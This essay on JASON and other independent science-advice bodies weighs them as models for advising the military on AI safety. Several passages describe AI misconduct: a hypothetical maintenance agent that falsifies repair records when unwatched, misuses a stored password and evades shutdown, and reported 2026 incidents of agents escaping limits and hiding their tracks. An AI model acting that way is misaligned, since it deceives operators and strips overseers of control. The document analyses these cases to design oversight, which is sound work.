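# JASON and cleared independent science advice as a model for AI safety advice to the military

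## What JASON is and how a study is done

JASON is a group of American scientists, most of them university professors, who hold security clearances and advise the US government on technical questions, chiefly in defense. The group has chosen its own members since 1960. Each summer the members, known as Jasons, spend several weeks in La Jolla, California, working on problems that government agencies have brought to them. An agency that commissions and pays for a study is called its sponsor. Sponsors have included the Defense Department, the Department of Energy, the intelligence agencies, and civilian offices such as the Census Bureau.

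JASON is an obvious precedent for having independent scientists advise armed forces on artificial intelligence. Its members see secret material, but their membership doesn't depend on the officials who hold that material.

### Members, founding and managers

Finkbeiner (2011), who has also written a history of JASON, put its membership at 30 to 40 in *JASON past, present, and future*, all with top-secret clearances. A 2019 National Public Radio story carried by WAMC, *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*, gave about 60. The group may have grown, or the two sources may have counted differently. For example, a count could include or omit senior advisers, a role in which Jasons can stay for as long as they like unless the group's management asks them to leave.

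JASON's founders were physicists, mostly theorists, and the early studies dealt with nuclear test bans and missile defense. The main customer was the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon office that funds high-risk research. By the early 1970s DARPA had branched out into materials and computing, and JASON, after some bitter argument, began to admit people from other fields. By the end of the 1980s it had computer scientists, astronomers, geoscientists, mathematicians, engineers and oceanographers. Biologists followed in the 1990s, when sponsors were asking about biological weapons. According to Finkbeiner, the group had to run cross-cultural training for the physicists and biologists, and taught physicists to sequence DNA. Physicists still made up half the membership in 2011.

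JASON grew out of the alarm that followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. In 1958 the physicists John Wheeler and Eugene Wigner and the economist Oskar Morgenstern started Project 137, a summer program that introduced academic physicists to military problems. The Pentagon was interested in a similar permanent institute, but Wheeler and Marvin "Murph" Goldberger, a participant in the program, both turned down offers to run it. A summer arrangement suited professors better because they could keep their university posts. Goldberger and four colleagues agreed on one at a meeting in Los Alamos in December 1959, and the first group of around 20 physicists met in January 1960, which is probably why some sources date JASON to 1959 and others to 1960. The Pentagon called it Project Sunrise. Goldberger's wife, Mildred, disliked that name and proposed Jason, after the Greek hero. The capitals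 don't stand for anything.

JASON's members are a few dozen professors scattered across the country who cannot administer a government contract themselves, so the group has always worked through a managing organization. *JASON Defense Advisory Group*, an entry in the archival database SNAC, lists three: the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) from 1959 to 1972, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) from 1973 to 1982, and the MITRE Corporation since 1983. IDA and MITRE both run federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are privately run, government-financed institutes with permanent staff. The managing organization handles the contract and administration but has no say in who joins, which JASON's own steering committee decides.

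Throughout JASON's history, one agency has held the main contract with the managing organization, and other agencies have commissioned and paid for studies through that contract. If that agency withdraws, the others lose this channel too.

Many accounts of JASON stop in 2019, when the Pentagon ended its JASON contract, but the group continued. *JASON Abides*, from the Federation of American Scientists, described MITRE as still running the group's administration while Congress was completing the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. JASON delivered a report through MITRE in March 2026.

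### One study, from question to report

A study starts with an agency that has a technical problem and wants an outside opinion. The sponsor sets out the question in a written statement, the tasking, which the Jasons help shape. "We work with the sponsor to find the right study," Gerald Joyce, a biochemist who was about to take over as head, told Finkbeiner. JASON wants specific, answerable questions whose answers somebody can use, and members call the alternative "standing around admiring the problem."

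One early question was whether the right satellite could detect the infrared signature of an enemy missile launch, which physics can settle. JASON does not take up policy questions, such as whether the United States should build a missile defense. Joyce also planned to tell sponsors that the Jasons didn't think they could do useful social science, which agencies occasionally requested in the hope of understanding insurgents and terrorists.

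As of 2011, five to ten sponsors brought questions each summer, and JASON had more requests than it could accept. About 60 percent of the work came from three regular customers: the Department of Energy, the Pentagon's research and engineering office and the intelligence community. The rest came from a changing set of agencies. To match people to questions, Joyce listed keywords for each member's expertise and then asked the regular sponsors which keywords they needed most.

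At a short meeting in spring, before the main session, agencies describe their problems and members get an early look at the summer's work. Because the Jasons are outsiders to the programs they review, the sponsor's scientists, officials and contractors then brief them on what the program is meant to do, what the tests have found and where the problems are. Much of this material is secret.

The main session lasts six weeks, with several studies running at once. The Jasons work in La Jolla at General Atomics, a defense and energy contractor, in what they describe as grubby little offices. They work out answers from equations and scientific first principles and argue about them at length. They occasionally do experiments, though JASON declined to give Finkbeiner any examples.

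JASON's advice on the army's rail gun shows what an answer looks like. A rail gun uses electric current instead of explosive propellant to drive a projectile along a pair of metal rails. The Jasons accepted that such a gun could shoot farther and faster than conventional artillery, but they concluded that making one small enough to mount on a tank, as the army wanted, would take too many unlikely breakthroughs. The Pentagon's research office canceled the program on their advice. The finding was narrow, covering one engineering obstacle to one form of one weapon, and it gave the official in charge something to act on.

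Attendance is the weak point in this arrangement. Six weeks is a large part of a professor's summer, and giving it up every year leaves less time for research and family. Some Jasons come for only four days a week, skip a summer, or show up only for particular studies. Members call the problem the "sticking coefficient," a joke borrowed from surface physics. It worries them because they think the value of the work depends on long arguments in person, and a new member needs years to learn how the agencies operate. In 2011 Joyce had been a member for 14 years, which was still less than the median length of membership.

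The Jasons who worked on a study write the report, which goes to the sponsor. Some reports are full-length and others are letters. *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*, from the Los Alamos Study Group, lists a letter report on the aging of pits (the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons) dated November 23, 2019, so a study can reach its sponsor well after the summer.

Many JASON studies are classified. Finkbeiner put the classified share at half to three-quarters, and the Los Alamos Study Group, a citizens' organization that follows the nuclear weapons laboratories, estimates that about half the reports are unclassified. Outsiders can't count secret reports, so neither figure is easy to check. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *NNSA Decision to Renew Jason Science Advisors Contract is the Right Call*, noted that classified reports often come with unclassified summaries, which its analysts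 have used to critique weapons programs.

### Clearance, need-to-know and classification

The United States restricts information whose release could harm national security by classifying it as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, in increasing order of the damage officials expect from disclosure. A clearance is an official finding, after a background investigation, that a person may see material up to a certain level. The holder must also need the particular information for assigned work, a condition known as need-to-know, and some programs also limit access to a list of approved people. Nuclear weapons information has its own rules, and the Department of Energy grants its own clearances for it.

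Even a Jason with a top-secret clearance depends on the sponsor to decide which documents and briefers are relevant to the question. Secrecy rules also limit who can check the result. Scientists normally send their work to strangers for peer review, but they can't do that with a secret program. The Jasons think they are most useful in checking this kind of work. They told Finkbeiner that classified science goes on in small, isolated communities of government scientists and can drift away from reality without anyone noticing.

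### Alignment, loss of control and the 2026 survey

Officials who use AI systems have a problem of this kind, and they use two terms to discuss it. Alignment concerns whether an AI system reliably pursues what its designers and users intend, even when nobody is watching or testing it. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside its authorized scope in ways its operators cannot promptly stop or correct.

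Suppose an air base uses an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, to keep aircraft ready to fly, and scores it by the number of aircraft on the ready list. The agent finds that it can raise its score by closing repair orders for repairs no mechanic has done, and it does so only in weeks when no inspector is sampling the records. This is a failure of alignment, but the commander can still switch the agent off if anyone finds out. Now suppose the agent also uses a stored password to enter another base's supply system, diverts parts it has no authority to touch, and keeps running on a second computer after its operators cut off the first. The operators have then lost control of it. A test that looked only for escapes would miss the false repair records, which could continue for years even with a working off switch.

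The supply-system half of that example is less far-fetched than it would have been a year or two ago. In July and August 2026, several incidents came to light in which a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, broke out of its limits and acted against real computer systems. Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, described agents that escaped their limits, hacked into another company's library of AI tools and appeared to conspire to hide their tracks. They also found that the government could barely agree on whether there was anything to worry about. When asked that September about AI and human extinction, President Trump said he had no concerns about that and was worried about losing the AI race. Many computer scientists also think the gravest warnings are overblown.

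The Pentagon is moving quickly. Its AI strategy of January 2026 says "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." A presidential memorandum in June told the Pentagon to speed up the delivery of frontier models to warfighters and intelligence analysts, and to rewrite its directive on autonomy in weapons.

The best evidence on what people inside the system think comes from a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 people, collected between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of the respondents, 87 percent were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience, and 47 percent had worked in the Defense Department.

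One question asked for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or higher. The web page for the survey, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, words the scenario more strongly, as AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it." It also presents the 33 percent as the share of respondents who expected this to happen, but in the full report it is the median estimate, meaning that half the respondents thought the chance was about one in three or more. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, so an official can learn little from the median about what the group as a whole believes.

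The sample also calls for caution. The institute sought out people with relevant experience, and 93 percent of them had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so the figures describe an engaged minority, not officials in general. The Future of Life Institute funded the survey. It is a nonprofit behind an October 2025 statement that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The timing may have pushed the results the other way, because the summer's incidents became public only after the survey closed. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the survey's lead author, said in *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, that she was sure the incidents would have influenced the results.

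One question more directly relevant to military use was whether operators could detect that an AI agent had exceeded its limits, step in and restore safe behavior. Forty-eight percent of respondents said this depended entirely on implementation, 26 percent thought it difficult or impossible, and none was highly confident that operators could do it. Respondents also saw no institution with the means to act on a warning sign. In the foreword, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, point to agreement that the government lacks its own dedicated, independent capacity to test and evaluate AI systems.

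## Choosing between a self-selected panel, an appointed board and a research center

A department that wants outsiders to examine a secret program usually turns to one of three kinds of body. JASON is a self-selected panel that works under contract. Officials choose the members of an appointed board and can remove them. The Pentagon's main scientific board is now the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board (STIB), created in 2026. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) hires permanent staff and works mostly for one agency under a long-term agreement.

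| | Self-selected panel (JASON) | Appointed board (STIB) | Research center (FFRDC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks and removes members | The panel's steering committee | The secretary or deputy secretary | The center's management hires and dismisses staff |
| Legal basis | A contract with a managing organization | The Federal Advisory Committee Act and a charter | Federal purchasing rules and a sponsoring agreement |
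| Permanent staff | A small administrative office | About three federal staff, plus contractors | Often hundreds |
| Access to secrets | Members hold clearances; the sponsor supplies material for each study | Depends on members' clearances and the task | Cleared staff and buildings, with standing access to the sponsor's data |
| Who sets the agenda | Sponsors propose; members help shape the question and can decline it | Senior officials, in written tasks | The sponsor, within the center's agreed mission |
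| Publication duties | None; the sponsor controls release | Open meetings and records, with exemptions | Few; the sponsor usually controls release |
| Cost | About $6.6 million a year | About $7.1 million a year | Tens of millions of dollars a year or more |
| Speed | Usually one summer, plus writing time | About four full meetings a year | Weeks for a quick question, years for a test program |

Cost is a poor reason for preferring a panel to a board. Levinson, in *Pentagon's Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition*, put average spending on JASON from fiscal 2014 at $6.6 million a year. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department since September 2025) estimated the cost of the Science, Technology and Innovation Board (STIB) at $7.1 million in the board's charter, *Science, Technology and Innovation Board Charter*. Most of STIB's money goes to contractors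 and travel, because the members serve without pay.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees*, critics at the time thought some committees duplicated one another, were inefficient and had too little oversight. The Act covers groups that the president or an agency sets up, or uses, to obtain collective advice. An agency that creates such a committee must file a charter with Congress, choose members with a fair balance of views and send a federal official to every meeting. The public can attend the meetings and read the records unless an exemption applies, such as the one for classified information.

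Most committees expire after two years unless the agency renews them. The current regulation, eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), also requires an agency head who wants to create or renew a committee by choice to explain in writing why it is essential and why no other government source could supply the advice.

The designated federal officer who attends the board's meetings has considerable power. At STIB, this officer calls or approves every meeting, approves the agenda and can adjourn the discussion. Members can say what they like, but only at meetings and on subjects that a department employee has approved.

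JASON works without any of this. The regulation excludes committees set up by a non-federal entity, unless the executive branch runs them in practice. An earlier version, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), gave a contractor as an example of such an entity. JASON fits the description, since its own steering committee decides who joins and MITRE, a contractor, administers it. The regulation doesn't mention JASON, so this is an inference from how the group works, but Pentagon practice is consistent with it. JASON isn't on the list of 42 committees in the Department of Defense's *DoD Advisory Committees* (2021), which includes two that Congress exempted from FACA.

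The Supreme Court has also read FACA narrowly, holding in 1989 that it didn't cover the American Bar Association committee that advised the Justice Department on candidates for federal judgeships. The department regularly used the committee's advice, but the association ran the committee.

A sponsor who wants to copy JASON therefore has to let the panel run itself. If the sponsor's officials began approving members, calling meetings or writing the agenda, a court could decide that they managed the group, and FACA would apply.

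FACA requires advisory panels to disclose their members, their budgets and at least the fact that a meeting took place. JASON sits outside the Act, so it doesn't have to disclose any of these to the public. Even its unclassified reports can be withheld. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2019), the Department of Agriculture refused to release a 2016 JASON study of crop production on the grounds that it was part of the department's internal deliberations.

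Exemption from FACA doesn't make a body independent, either. The two exempt committees on the Pentagon's 2021 list advise the National Security Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites. Each agency's director appoints the members of its committee.

### Removals from the Pentagon's boards

Officials who appoint a board can also remove its members. According to Fox News' *Firings, resignations rock Pentagon in final weeks of Trump term*, the Pentagon removed 11 members of the Defense Policy Board in November 2020, after President Trump lost the election, including the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Madeleine Albright. A defense official described the removals as "long-considered changes."

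Acting Defense Secretary Christopher Miller next removed nine members of the Defense Business Board, which advises on management. He gave seats to Corey Lewandowski and David Bossie, who had both helped run Trump's 2016 campaign, according to WISH-TV's *Trump purges Pentagon advisory board and gives seats to former campaign managers*. The Pentagon then named ten new members to the Defense Policy Board, including former House speaker Newt Gingrich. It stressed their experience in defense and national security in a statement reported in Defense News' *Newt Gingrich and loyalists tapped for Defense Policy Board*.

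Blank, an entrepreneur, resigned from the Defense Business Board in December 2020. In his resignation letter (Blank, 2020), he wrote that after several meetings he still couldn't tell which party his colleagues belonged to, and that the administration had spent the past year replacing members of every defense advisory board with party loyalists. He knew these boards from inside, but his letter can't show whether the new members gave worse advice.

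The next defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, went much further. Early in 2021 he suspended the boards' work and dismissed nearly all the members whom the secretary had the power to appoint, effective no later than February 16. Garamone reported in *Secretary of Defense Austin Directs 'Zero-Based Review' of DOD Advisory Committees* that the committees had hundreds of advisers. The order removed Miller's appointees and everyone on the Defense Science Board, a body of technical experts. Senator Elizabeth Warren welcomed the order and asked for stronger ethics rules, according to her office's *Warren Applauds Secretary Austin's Decision to Suspend Dozens of Pentagon Advisory Boards* (2021).

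The third clear-out came under Pete Hegseth in 2025. A March 7 memo paused the boards' work for a 45-day review (Bertuca, *Pentagon launches review of advisory boards*, 2025). Each sponsoring office had to explain in one page how its board's advice had helped the country and fitted the president's goals. On April 23 Hegseth ended the service of all members on the committees under review and gave sponsors two days to tell them. *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (Department of Defense, 2025) contains both the order and the review memo.

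The review included committees exempt from FACA. The memo also ordered officials to revoke the security clearances of members of a diversity and inclusion committee that the Pentagon was abolishing. The government grants the clearances in all three forms, so it could revoke those of a self-selected panel too.

Both general clear-outs stopped work in progress on every affected board. If one of those boards had been halfway through a study of whether an AI system concealed its failures, the study would have stopped, and new members would have had to learn the subject from the beginning. Still, a new secretary can reasonably want advisers who work on current priorities, and some of the more than 40 committees were probably no longer useful.

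Having the president or Congress appoint a board's members can give them some protection from the secretary. Both orders spared members appointed this way, as *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members* (Maher, 2025) reports for the second. However, a president can usually remove his own appointees, and creating such seats takes an act of Congress or a presidential order.

### The 2026 merger

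On January 29, 2026, Hegseth ordered the merger of the Defense Science Board, founded in 1956, with the Defense Innovation Board, founded in 2016. In *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026), the Department of War blamed "indecisive overlapping groups" for delays. In a later release, it promised "one voice for innovation" in place of competing recommendations.

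The science board had mostly written reports on specific problems, such as how to reform weapons testing, while the innovation board had brought in business leaders such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. According to Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026), the Pentagon adopted the innovation board's advice on large-scale cloud computing and, in 2020, its ethical principles for military AI. A single board is easier for a defense secretary to use, but on a question as unsettled as AI alignment, he could learn more from two groups of experts who disagree than from one agreed answer.

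STIB's charter took effect on February 25, 2026, and runs for two years unless the department renews it. The board may have up to 40 members, who serve terms of one to four years. The department must renew each appointment every year, so a member with a four-year term can lose the seat after one year. STIB can study only what the secretary, the deputy secretary or the under secretary for research and engineering assigns in writing, and it doesn't advise on individual purchases.

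The office of the under secretary, Emil Michael, pays for the board and gathers names for it, and he reviews the list of candidates with the Pentagon's White House liaison. He also directs the study topics, and the board's advice goes to the secretary through him. In January 2026 the Pentagon moved to bring its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office more closely under him. A STIB study of military AI would therefore examine programs under the same official who chose its topic and would receive its findings first.

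STIB's two permanent subcommittees, each with up to 15 members, must take their findings to the full board and may not brief the department directly, even informally. If five AI experts on a subcommittee discovered a serious fault, they would have to wait for the board to deliberate, and it expects to meet four times a year.

The board had reached 33 members by June (Edwards, 2026, *DOW Names New Science, Technology & Innovation Board Members*). Its chair, Milan Nikolich, came from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The official list identifies 15 members as holding doctorates and eight as retired officers. Others are former senior officials or investors. One member, Christopher Miller, carried out the Business Board removals in 2020 as acting secretary.

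STIB's first tasks are studies that Congress required on Kwajalein Atoll and its missile test site, and work on how the department delivers software. STIB held a closed meeting in Huntsville, Alabama, from May 12 to 14, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026). The innovation board used to hold public meetings while the science board met in private, and one closed meeting isn't enough to show which practice STIB will follow.

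Hegseth has been refilling other boards too. sUAS News' *Department of War Establishes New Defense Policy Board* (2026) lists 15 members, including Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies. *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Air Force named 14 members to its own board in July. Investors and executives know the industry well, but they may have a financial stake in the advice they give on AI safety. STIB's members must file the financial disclosures that ethics rules require and deliberate free of conflicts of interest. The charter doesn't specify how strictly the department will apply these requirements to, for example, an investor in a company whose model is under study.

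### Federally funded research and development centers

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a long-term partner of one agency. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, allows an agency to sponsor one when it has a lasting research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. A university, a nonprofit or a company runs the center. The agency and the operator sign a sponsoring agreement of up to five years, which covers the center's mission, whether it may work for anyone else and how they would close it. Before renewing the agreement, the agency reviews whether it still needs the center and how well the center has performed.

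The center gives up much of its commercial freedom in return for access to sensitive government files and private suppliers' proprietary data, which ordinary contractors normally can't see. It must disclose its affairs to its sponsor and stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning business interests that could bias its advice. It also may not compete with ordinary companies for federal contracts, except contracts to run an FFRDC. If a center tests an AI company's system and finds it unsafe, it can't then bid to build the replacement. A company therefore has less to fear from giving its test records to such a center than to a professor who consults for a rival.

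A research center's greatest advantage for work on AI is probably its permanent staff. A frontier model can change several times in a year, and somebody has to rerun the tests each time, keep the records and notice when a new version behaves differently. Professors who meet for six weeks in summer can't do that. Several FFRDCs already have cleared computing facilities and staff who know the military's systems, and one of them, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, works on the testing and security of military AI.

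A research center's weakness is that it depends on one main customer. The sponsor decides what the center works on and whether to renew its agreement, and it can usually hold back a report. This can affect the advice without any threat. A project leader who wants next year's funding has a reason to phrase bad news gently, and after ten years on a program the staff may have helped to design what they are judging. The sponsor also measures the center's performance, and The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age* reports that the department has announced a new framework for doing so. Blunt advice could raise or lower a center's score, depending on the framework's criteria.

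For many years, Congress has barred the Pentagon from using money in the annual defense spending acts to establish a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), and has limited how much staff time the Pentagon can buy from existing ones. Unless Congress drops the ban, an AI group would have to fit inside an existing center and compete with its other projects for staff time.

For most of its existence, JASON has been housed alongside these centers. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 23 No. 23* described it as a small fraction of the business of MITRE, which earns nearly all its money by running federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). When the Pentagon planned to rebid the JASON contract, it limited the competition to nonprofit organizations and FFRDCs and required the winner to have a top-secret facility clearance. A new panel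 would probably need a similar host, which would have its own relationship with the sponsor to protect.

### The National Academies and other countries

An agency can also pay for a study by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private institution that Congress chartered to advise the government. The Academies choose the committee and can recruit members with clearances for secret subjects. Under a separate section of FACA, the agency may not manage or control the committee, and the Academies must let the public comment on proposed members. They must also publish the final report or, if it contains secrets, a shortened version without them. JASON doesn't have to publish its reports. But an Academies study often takes more than a year, and the committee disbands when it finishes, so this route suits a large question that won't change much in the meantime.

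No other country has a well-documented equivalent of JASON. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for example, takes outside scientific advice from an expert committee whose members it appoints. Another country could have a secret self-selecting panel, but a government that wants to copy JASON has only the American record to learn from.

### Which questions suit which form

Suppose an air base's AI agent closes repair orders for repairs that no mechanic has done, and the company that built the agent offers a monitoring program that it claims would catch this. Whether the monitor could do so is a narrow technical question, and an honest answer may embarrass the office that bought the agent. A self-selected panel is strongest on this kind of question because its members have university jobs to go back to and the office can't replace them with friendlier people. As the Federation of American Scientists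 observed, independence doesn't guarantee that the members will be right or effective, and the demand for independent evaluations is limited. The panel would also be a poor choice for checking the monitor again in October, when the company updates the model.

The base's commander has a different problem. Nobody has decided what an agent may do without a person's approval or who answers for false records. JASON turns down such policy questions. An appointed board can take them, because its members include people who have run large parts of the department and know which office would have to change its rules. Its advice also carries weight with the secretary who chose its members. The best evidence for this is the 2020 AI principles, which a board drafted and the whole department adopted. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 doesn't mention them, so a board's influence may not last.

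The rest is routine testing, which takes most of the labor. Someone has to build a mock supply system, run the agent through thousands of repair orders with and without an inspector watching, and repeat the exercise for each new version. An FFRDC can do this for years and compare the results across suppliers. Its staff will eventually trust their own tests more than they should, as most people do, so a panel of outsiders could spend a summer looking for ways an agent might pass the tests dishonestly. The panel would need the center's records, and the department should write that access into the center's agreement before testing begins.

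## What makes the advisers independent

JASON's sponsors pay for its studies, supply the secret documents and decide whether to come back the next summer. That gives them considerable leverage over people whose job is to tell them when a program won't work. Five arrangements counter that leverage. Members choose their successors, earn their living elsewhere, work for several agencies, can refuse a question, and deal with the government through a contractor. Each arrangement has a weakness, and a new body could copy all five and still have timid advisers.

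### Members choose their successors

JASON's own steering committee invites new members, so an official can't reward a loyal scientist with a seat or add friendly members before an awkward study. Puzzanghera (2002), in *Pentagon alienating elite science advisers*, listed the group's standards at the time as significant research accomplishments, a tenured post at a research university and a willingness to commit to the long summer session.

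Other small, fast groups of academics lack this protection. Finkbeiner gave the example of the Information Science and Technology group, which advises DARPA. DARPA created the group and helps choose its members, who typically leave after a few years. A Jason can stay for decades, and no official can drop a member by letting a term expire.

The danger is that members will choose new members like themselves. Nobody outside the group can overrule their choices, and a sponsor who thinks the group lacks some expertise can only ask for it or stop funding the group.

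### The 2002 dispute with DARPA

DARPA tried to overrule JASON's members in late 2001 by insisting that the group admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer, according to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002). One executive came from an Internet-related company and the other from a computer firm, but the Jasons who spoke to Puzzanghera wouldn't name them. The members discussed the three and concluded that they fell short of the group's standards. Those standards included a tenured professorship, so company executives were unlikely to qualify.

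When JASON refused, DARPA canceled its contract, which was worth $1.5 million a year. This also cut off money from the Department of Energy and other agencies, which came through the same contract. Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, in *Essentially Annihilated*, put that money at $2.25 million a year. DARPA could therefore cut off JASON's whole budget while supplying about 40 percent of it.

DARPA's director, Tony Tether, declined to comment. His spokeswoman, Jan Walker, told Puzzanghera that the Jasons had been very valuable in the Cold War, on physics problems such as detecting submarines, but had chosen to stay focused on physics after the agency's needs moved to information technology. Members called this nonsense, pointing out that nearly 40 percent of them had doctorates in fields other than physics and that the group had produced ten reports on biological issues between 1997 and 2001. That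 was a good answer to the charge that JASON was stuck in the Cold War, but a weaker one to Walker's complaint about information technology, which the biology reports didn't address.

The Jasons suspected another motive. Several told Physics Today that DARPA wanted some control over the group's agenda, and Steven Block, a Stanford biophysicist, blamed political influence. Some of JASON's findings did conflict with the Bush administration's positions on missile defense and on whether the country might need to resume nuclear testing. Congressional staff told the magazine that people on Capitol Hill widely saw the move as political. But almost all of this comes from the Jasons and their allies. DARPA wouldn't discuss the nominees, and without their names an outsider can't judge whether they would have been useful members.

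Secrecy News (2002), a newsletter on government secrecy, traced the quarrel to two conceptions of JASON. An agency often specifies the skills it wants from a contractor, but it doesn't normally choose the members of a panel that reviews its work. DARPA could have asked for more computer scientists and let the group choose them. That request would have been reasonable and much harder for JASON to refuse.

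JASON had little time to find a new sponsor. On March 26, 2002, Representative Rush Holt of New Jersey, a physicist by training, wrote to congressional leaders asking them to help reinstate the group. He warned that the spring meeting depended on a decision by April 1, and that letting the Defense Department choose members would compromise "the objectivity and independence of the group's advice." The American Institute of Physics printed his letter in its bulletin *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002). The White House science adviser, John Marburger, publicly praised the Jasons. Steven Koonin, a Caltech physicist who was then JASON's chair, said the group would hold its spring meeting even without a contract.

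The decisive step was a short note from the office of the Secretary of Defense to the research and engineering office, which oversees DARPA, asking whether it made sense to keep JASON. Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022) recounts that the government created the research and engineering office soon after Sputnik to oversee all defense research. The office therefore had the authority and the money to reverse DARPA's decision in practice. It signed a $3.3 million contract on May 10, with MITRE still as manager, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002). The Jasons met that summer as usual and had about 15 studies to work on. Koonin said the dispute had already delayed projects, some of them relevant to counterterrorism. In 2011 JASON still wasn't working for DARPA.

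Finkbeiner concluded that a government wanting the truth needs an adviser "independent enough to divorce you." JASON was willing to lose its main customer over three names, and it kept its rule. But it survived only because a more senior office wanted it, and the new contract covered less than eight months. In 2019 that same office, under a new name, dropped JASON. A new panel should expect a similar fight and keep enough money in reserve for one summer without its main sponsor.

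### Members earn their living elsewhere

In 2002 all the Jasons were tenured professors, according to Physics Today. A university can't easily dismiss a tenured professor, and can't do so because a general disliked a report. The members also depend little on their pay from JASON. Finkbeiner gave the rate as $850 a day in 2004, and said members could make ten times more by consulting for industry. A Jason who worked every weekday of a six-week session would have earned about $25,500, which would supplement a professor's salary but not replace it.

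Tenure protects a professor's job but little else. Many professors depend on government grants to pay students and run laboratories, so a scientist could worry that the agency that commissioned a study and disliked its findings would also review their next grant application. The tenure requirement also excludes talented people who are too young to have it or who work in companies.

JASON hasn't always strictly required its members to be independent of the institutions it reviews. Claire Max, an astronomer and plasma physicist, became the first woman in the group in 1983. AIP's summary of her oral history suggests that she joined while at the Livermore laboratory, before she became a professor at Santa Cruz. Livermore designs nuclear weapons, and JASON reviews its work. An expert from such a laboratory can be very useful on a panel if they stay out of studies of their own employer.

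### Several agencies commission studies

JASON has several customers, so it can keep working after losing one, unless the others pay through that customer, as they did in 2002.

A second benefit is that an office with no stake in a program can pay JASON to review it. Peter Zimmerman, formerly a senior arms-control official in President Clinton's State Department, wrote that he spent $20,000 on a JASON review of a proposed "hafnium bomb," which its backers claimed could be the size of a hand grenade and have the power of a small atomic bomb. The Jasons found fatal flaws. Congress killed the program soon afterward, and Zimmerman estimated that this saved at least tens of millions of dollars, according to POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*. He was defending JASON at the time and had commissioned the study himself, so he may have given it too much credit. Still, the bomb's promoters would have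 had little reason to commission that review.

Small customers alone can't keep JASON running, because it needs enough work to cover its administrative costs. A person familiar with the program told Defense One (*The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program*, 2019) that it was built to produce 10 to 15 studies a year and couldn't run on one. A body that advises militaries on AI would be safer with two contracts, held by different departments, so that each could take on the other's studies in an emergency. This would require more paperwork, and lawyers in both departments would probably object.

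### The group may refuse a question

Advisers' ability to refuse a study is most useful before the work starts, while the sponsor is still writing the tasking. Suppose the office that bought an AI maintenance agent asks whether the agent passed its acceptance test. It did, but a commander learns very little from that, because the doubt is whether the agent keeps honest records in weeks when nobody checks them. Advisers who must accept whatever the office sends will report the pass, but if they can decline the study, they have a chance of getting the question changed.

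JASON could easily turn down studies in 2011, when it had more work than it needed. But its income depended on billable hours, and Gerald Joyce, its incoming head, told Finkbeiner that "our budget is the sum of what we're doing." In a lean year, each refusal leaves a gap in the budget, so the group is most vulnerable to pressure when it has the fewest sponsors.

If advisers refuse a study, the sponsor can also take the question to someone more willing or drop it. The Jasons do work on some ideas of their own, as Dyson and colleagues note, but an unsponsored study won't get far inside a secret program whose managers don't want outsiders.

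This biases what JASON gets to see. Officials told Finkbeiner that they don't ask JASON unless they really want the answer. They described a hypothetical director whose science board recommends further research on a doubtful technology. He suspects the board is being polite, so he turns to JASON, because giving the Jasons an unworkable technology is "like throwing raw meat to a lion." A director who would prefer not to know won't ask, and his program may be the one that most needs review. Congress has partly closed this gap for nuclear weapons by occasionally refusing to renew a program's funding until JASON has reviewed it.

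### A contractor stands between the group and the sponsor

JASON's founders first considered setting up a private company. Charles Townes, a physicist who was then chief scientist of IDA, which first managed JASON, talked them out of it. John Foster, a physicist who later ran the Pentagon's research office, said in the AIP interview *John S. Foster* that Townes was right, since hundreds of companies now do what some early members wanted JASON to do. A company must win its next contract to pay its staff, whereas JASON's members have no staff to lay off and can return to their universities.

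The managing contractor, MITRE, also separates officials from individual members. An official who is angry about a report can complain to MITRE or end the contract, but the report's author doesn't work for him. When JASON changed sponsors in 2002, MITRE continued to handle its administration, so the group didn't have to rebuild its offices and security arrangements a month before the summer session.

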